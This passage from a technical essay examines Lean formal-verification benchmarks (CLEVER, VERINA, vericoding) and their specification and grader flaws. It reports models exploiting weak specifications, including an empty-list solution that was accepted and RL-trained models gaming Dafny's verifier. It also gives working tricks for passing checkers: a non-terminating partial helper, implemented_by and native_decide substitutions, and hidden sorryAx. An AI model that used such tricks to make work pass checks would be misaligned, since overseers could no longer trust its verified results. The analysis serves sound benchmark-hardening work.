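*VERINA* (2025) appeared in the same month and has 189 problems. It tests more combinations of tasks, such as proving that given code meets a given specification. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical task with a separate precondition and postcondition. The function takes a list and a proof `h` that one number occurs in the list once and all others twice. The theorem states that the result satisfies the postcondition. It covers only lists of this form, and the compiled program does not check that its input is one.

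*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest of the three benchmarks, with 12,504 formal specifications. Of these, 7,141 are in Lean and the rest are in Dafny and Verus, two systems that leave most of the proving to automatic solvers. The Lean part includes the problems from CLEVER and VERINA, but the model receives the specification and writes only the function, the proof and any helper definitions. None of the three benchmarks includes Rocq.

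### The clause under "program termination"

CLEVER's comment suggests that the clause below it makes the model prove termination. The quantifier is "there exists", and as the section on partial definitions explained, every total function has a result in this sense. The whole clause therefore reduces to the claim that the function's value has the required property:

```
example (f : α → β) (x : α) (S : β → Prop) :
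    (∃ r, f x = r ∧ S r) ↔ S (f x) := by simp
```

Changing the quantifier to get the usual form of partial correctness, "for every r, if f x = r then S r", would make no difference, because that also reduces to S (f x). When the return type has no value that represents "no result", the template cannot distinguish partial from total correctness.

Any evidence of termination has to come from how the model defined the function. Bursuc and colleagues print one example in which the definition provides that evidence. Problem LC0045 asks for a variant of the Fibonacci sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a helper that recurses structurally on n and carries four consecutive values, then proved by induction that all four are correct. Lean would not have accepted the helper if its recursion could continue forever.

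Other definitions can satisfy the template but never return. Suppose the task in a CLEVER-style problem were to find the smallest value of a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. Dorais's `min`, from the section on partial fixpoints, provably has the right value for every such function, so it would pass even though the compiled program would never return an answer.

The template can also be too demanding. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER and found two problems that nobody can currently solve because they depend on open conjectures. Problem 123 concerns the Collatz sequence. Problem 39 requires a function that returns the nth prime Fibonacci number for every n, which exists only if there are infinitely many such numbers. A search that is correct whenever it returns is easy to write, but it can't earn credit in CLEVER.

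Recursion can cause trouble in the specification step too. A CLEVER specification is a statement about the function `implementation`, so it can contain the function's own recursive equation. Thakur and colleagues give an example for Fibonacci numbers and advise against this style because it reveals the algorithm. For the Collatz count it would be worse, because no function satisfies the equation at 0. CLEVER tests whether two specifications P and Q are equivalent with a theorem of this form:

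∀ f, (∀ x, P f x) ↔ (∀ x, Q f x).

If no function satisfies either specification, both sides of the equivalence are false for every f and the theorem holds. The impossible Collatz equation would therefore count as equivalent to any other impossible specification. Sosso and colleagues report two such vacuous equivalences, on problems 67 and 160. They suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring that each have a function that satisfies it.

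### Which constructs the checkers reject

According to Sosso and colleagues, CLEVER's grading script checks whether the file compiles and contains no `sorry`. The vericoding benchmark's Lean prompt lists more constructs to avoid: `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `unsafe`, `Unchecked.cast` and `@[extern]`. It does not mention `partial`, `implemented_by` or `native_decide`. A separate script screens the answers for ways around the proof checker that Bursuc and colleagues knew of or discovered during their experiments.

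A rule against `partial` may seem unnecessary. The benchmarks usually give the main function a plain return type such as `List Int`, and a model can prove hardly anything about a partial function with such a type. But a model that can add helpers can give one of them a return type that carries the specification, like that of `above` in the section on partial definitions. Let `Good l r` be the specification, and suppose that the model has proved `good_exists`, which states that every list has a good result:

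```
instance (l : List Int) : Nonempty {r : List Int // Good l r} :=
  let ⟨r, h⟩ := good_exists l
  ⟨⟨r, h⟩⟩

partial def loop (l : List Int) : {r : List Int // Good l r} :=
  loop l

def implementation (l : List Int) : List Int := (loop l).val

theorem correctness (l : List Int) :
    ∃ result, implementation l = result ∧ Good l result :=
  ⟨_, rfl, (loop l).property⟩
```

The theorem is true, but the program loops on every input. For most exercises this trick saves no work, since the easiest way to prove that a correct result exists is to write a function that computes it. It would help where proving existence is much easier than proving an algorithm correct. For example, CLEVER's problem 32 asks for an approximate root of a polynomial of odd degree. Sosso and colleagues found that the problem lacks a precondition, but in a repaired version existence would follow from the intermediate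 value theorem. Proving that a numerical method finds the root takes considerably more work.

Running an example with a time limit would reveal the loop. CLEVER runs example tests but leaves the results out of its main score. However, a model could still pass these tests by proving the theorem about one definition and using `implemented_by` to make the tests run different, unverified code.

A model that also used `native_decide` could exploit a wrong replacement, like the one for `next` in the section on compiled code, to prove any specification. An admitted termination obligation would also allow this, and would let a model "solve" the Collatz problem. Both CLEVER and the vericoding benchmark forbid `sorry`, but searching the text for the word does not reliably detect it. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) checked the axioms behind every accepted proof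 in their experiments on competition mathematics. With 128 attempts per problem, they discarded 8 proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B found by plain sampling and 19 that it found with a tree search. All of these had compiled and passed a search for `sorry`, but they depended on `sorryAx`.

### Current scores

The table shows the highest scores that these papers report. They are hard to compare because the tasks and the computing budgets differ.

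| Task | Score | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, both stages | 1 of 161 | Several models from early 2025 | Thakur and colleagues, May 2025 |
| CLEVER, both stages | 59 of 161 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sosso and colleagues, May 2026 |
| CLEVER, function and proof, on the 78 problems without known defects | 72 of 78 | GPT-5.4 | Sosso and colleagues, May 2026 |
| CLEVER, proof only | 54.0% | Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
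| VERINA, proof only | 68.8% | Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | Li and colleagues, 2026 |
| Vericoding in Lean, function and proof | 17.9% | GPT-5 | Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 |
| Vericoding in Lean, solved by at least one of nine models | 26.8% | All nine | Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 |

The only problem solved in 2025 was adding two integers. The models in the first row had ten minutes per problem, while the 2026 models worked as agents that could search Lean's libraries and run the prover repeatedly. The vericoding scores are a poor guide to current systems because they come from mid-2025 models that had only five attempts for most tasks.

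A high score on CLEVER is also weaker evidence of correct code than it appears. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. Claude produced accepted functions and proofs for 104 problems, 34 of which had defects. Some of those 34 functions may still do what the English descriptions ask, but their proofs are not evidence that they do.

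### Models that exploit weak specifications

The best-documented way for a model to avoid a hard proof is to find a gap in the specification. In the vericoding benchmark, problem LC0033 asks for a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its specification, which came from CLEVER, requires the result to be sorted and to satisfy this condition:

```
∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1
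```

A model wrote a function that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted its proof. The specification's equivalence holds for the empty result because both sides are false for every x. The left side is false because the list has no elements, and the right side is false because it requires x to occur exactly once in the result. The specification allows any sorted list without repetitions whose elements all come from `l`. For the input [3, 1, 3], it allows four lists, of which only [1, 3] is the intended answer.

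Brackets around the first equivalence would not repair the condition, because every integer would then have to occur exactly once in the result. A correct version needs an implication:

```
∀ x, (x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l) ∧
     (x ∈ result → result.count x = 1)
```

Sosso and colleagues found a similar confusion of "and" with "implies" in 15 of CLEVER's reference specifications. The task file for LC0033 also included an example with the expected output as a comment, and the empty list would have failed that example.

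Bursuc and colleagues then inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original problem. Bursuc and colleagues point out that a model that solves such a task has still done what the task asks, but the success rate alone overstates how many of the intended programs have been verified.

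Training can make the problem much worse. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when Dafny's verifier accepted the result. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again, letting the model respond to the verifier's messages over several turns. The pass rate on the cleaned tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because both the tasks and the training method changed, the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result was due to exploitation.

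Mathematics benchmarks have similar defects. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them Lean confirmed a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses. Many of the versions are copies of one another, so the same defect can count several times. One problem assumed that a sequence has no period smaller than N. The formal version also ruled out the period 0, which every sequence has, so no sequence satisfied the hypothesis and the theorem was vacuous.

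### Evidence about recursion itself

None of these cases depends on how a function recurses. The solution to LC0033 doesn't recurse at all, and the mathematics benchmarks don't ask for programs. The cases show that models find gaps in checkers, which makes it plausible that they would use `partial` or fuel in the same way, but this is not direct evidence that they do.

The closest published evidence comes from Sosso and colleagues, who traced seven failures on five CLEVER problems to the functions Claude had written. Some of these functions had a fixed amount of fuel that was too small for some inputs. Claude could not prove the functions correct and reported the problem, so the attempts earned no credit.

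The theorem exposed the missing fuel because the function had a plain return type, so CLEVER's specification also applied to the value it returned when its fuel ran out. For example, Thakur and colleagues print a possible solution to the root-finding problem that starts from the guess 1 and improves it by a version of Newton's method that leaves the exponents out of the derivative. It stops when the polynomial's value is small enough or after a million steps. For x³ + x² − x + 1, the guess alternates between 1 and −1, and the polynomial equals 2 at both. After a million steps the function returns 1, so the correctness theorem is false. The difficult part of this problem is showing that the fuel is sufficient. Thakur and colleagues say it is termination, but that is easy to prove once the function has fuel.

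If the return type were `Option` and the specification applied only to returned numbers, a function could satisfy the specification even if it had too little fuel or always returned `none`.

There appears to be no published case of a model earning credit on one of these benchmarks with a `partial` definition or an admitted termination proof. Bursuc and colleagues found no cheating in their sample beyond what their script had caught, but the sample was small, and a looping helper with a complete proof is easy to overlook. Models may also have had little reason to build such a helper, since finding a weak specification takes less work.

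### Whether to ban partial definitions and fuel

SafeVerify, the file-comparison tool from the previous section, already rejects every definition marked `partial`. This rule restricts little in exercises like those in HumanEval, because nearly all of them have solutions that terminate, and a model that cannot prove termination has not finished the task.

The rule is much less suitable for interpreters, or for web servers, which should run until someone stops them. A programmer could legitimately write a server's main loop as a partial function that reads a request, calls an ordinary function to compute the answer, and then calls itself. The partial loop doesn't weaken theorems about the ordinary function, but SafeVerify would still reject the file.

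A ban on fuel would be worse, because it would exclude the approach used in Lean4Lean and parts of CompCert. It would also be hard to enforce, because fuel is an ordinary number with no keyword to mark it, so a script cannot easily distinguish it from any other argument that counts down.

I think it would be better for the grader to reject `partial` only in the functions the theorem is about and the functions they call. This would catch the looping helper above and allow the server. The grader need not ban fuel if the theorem covers every input and rules out an unfinished result, as CLEVER's does.

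For searches that may never end, benchmark authors could change the return type to `Option` and ask for two theorems:

```
∀ n r, implementation n = some r → spec n r
∀ n, (∃ r, spec n r) → ∃ r, implementation n = some r
```

The first is partial correctness, and the second is completeness, which excludes a function that always returns `none`. With this template, a model could solve CLEVER's problem on Fibonacci primes by defining the search as a partial fixpoint and proving both theorems, without having to prove that there are infinitely many Fibonacci primes. The same approach would make the Collatz problem feasible. The grader would still have to run the program on examples, since a function like Dorais's `min`, with its result wrapped in `some`, can satisfy both theorems.

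The disadvantage is that authors would have more to get right, and half of CLEVER's simpler specifications already contained errors. The template also does not suit a server, which has no final result. A benchmark for servers would need a theorem about what the program has done after any number of steps, like those Owens and colleagues proved for programs that print forever.
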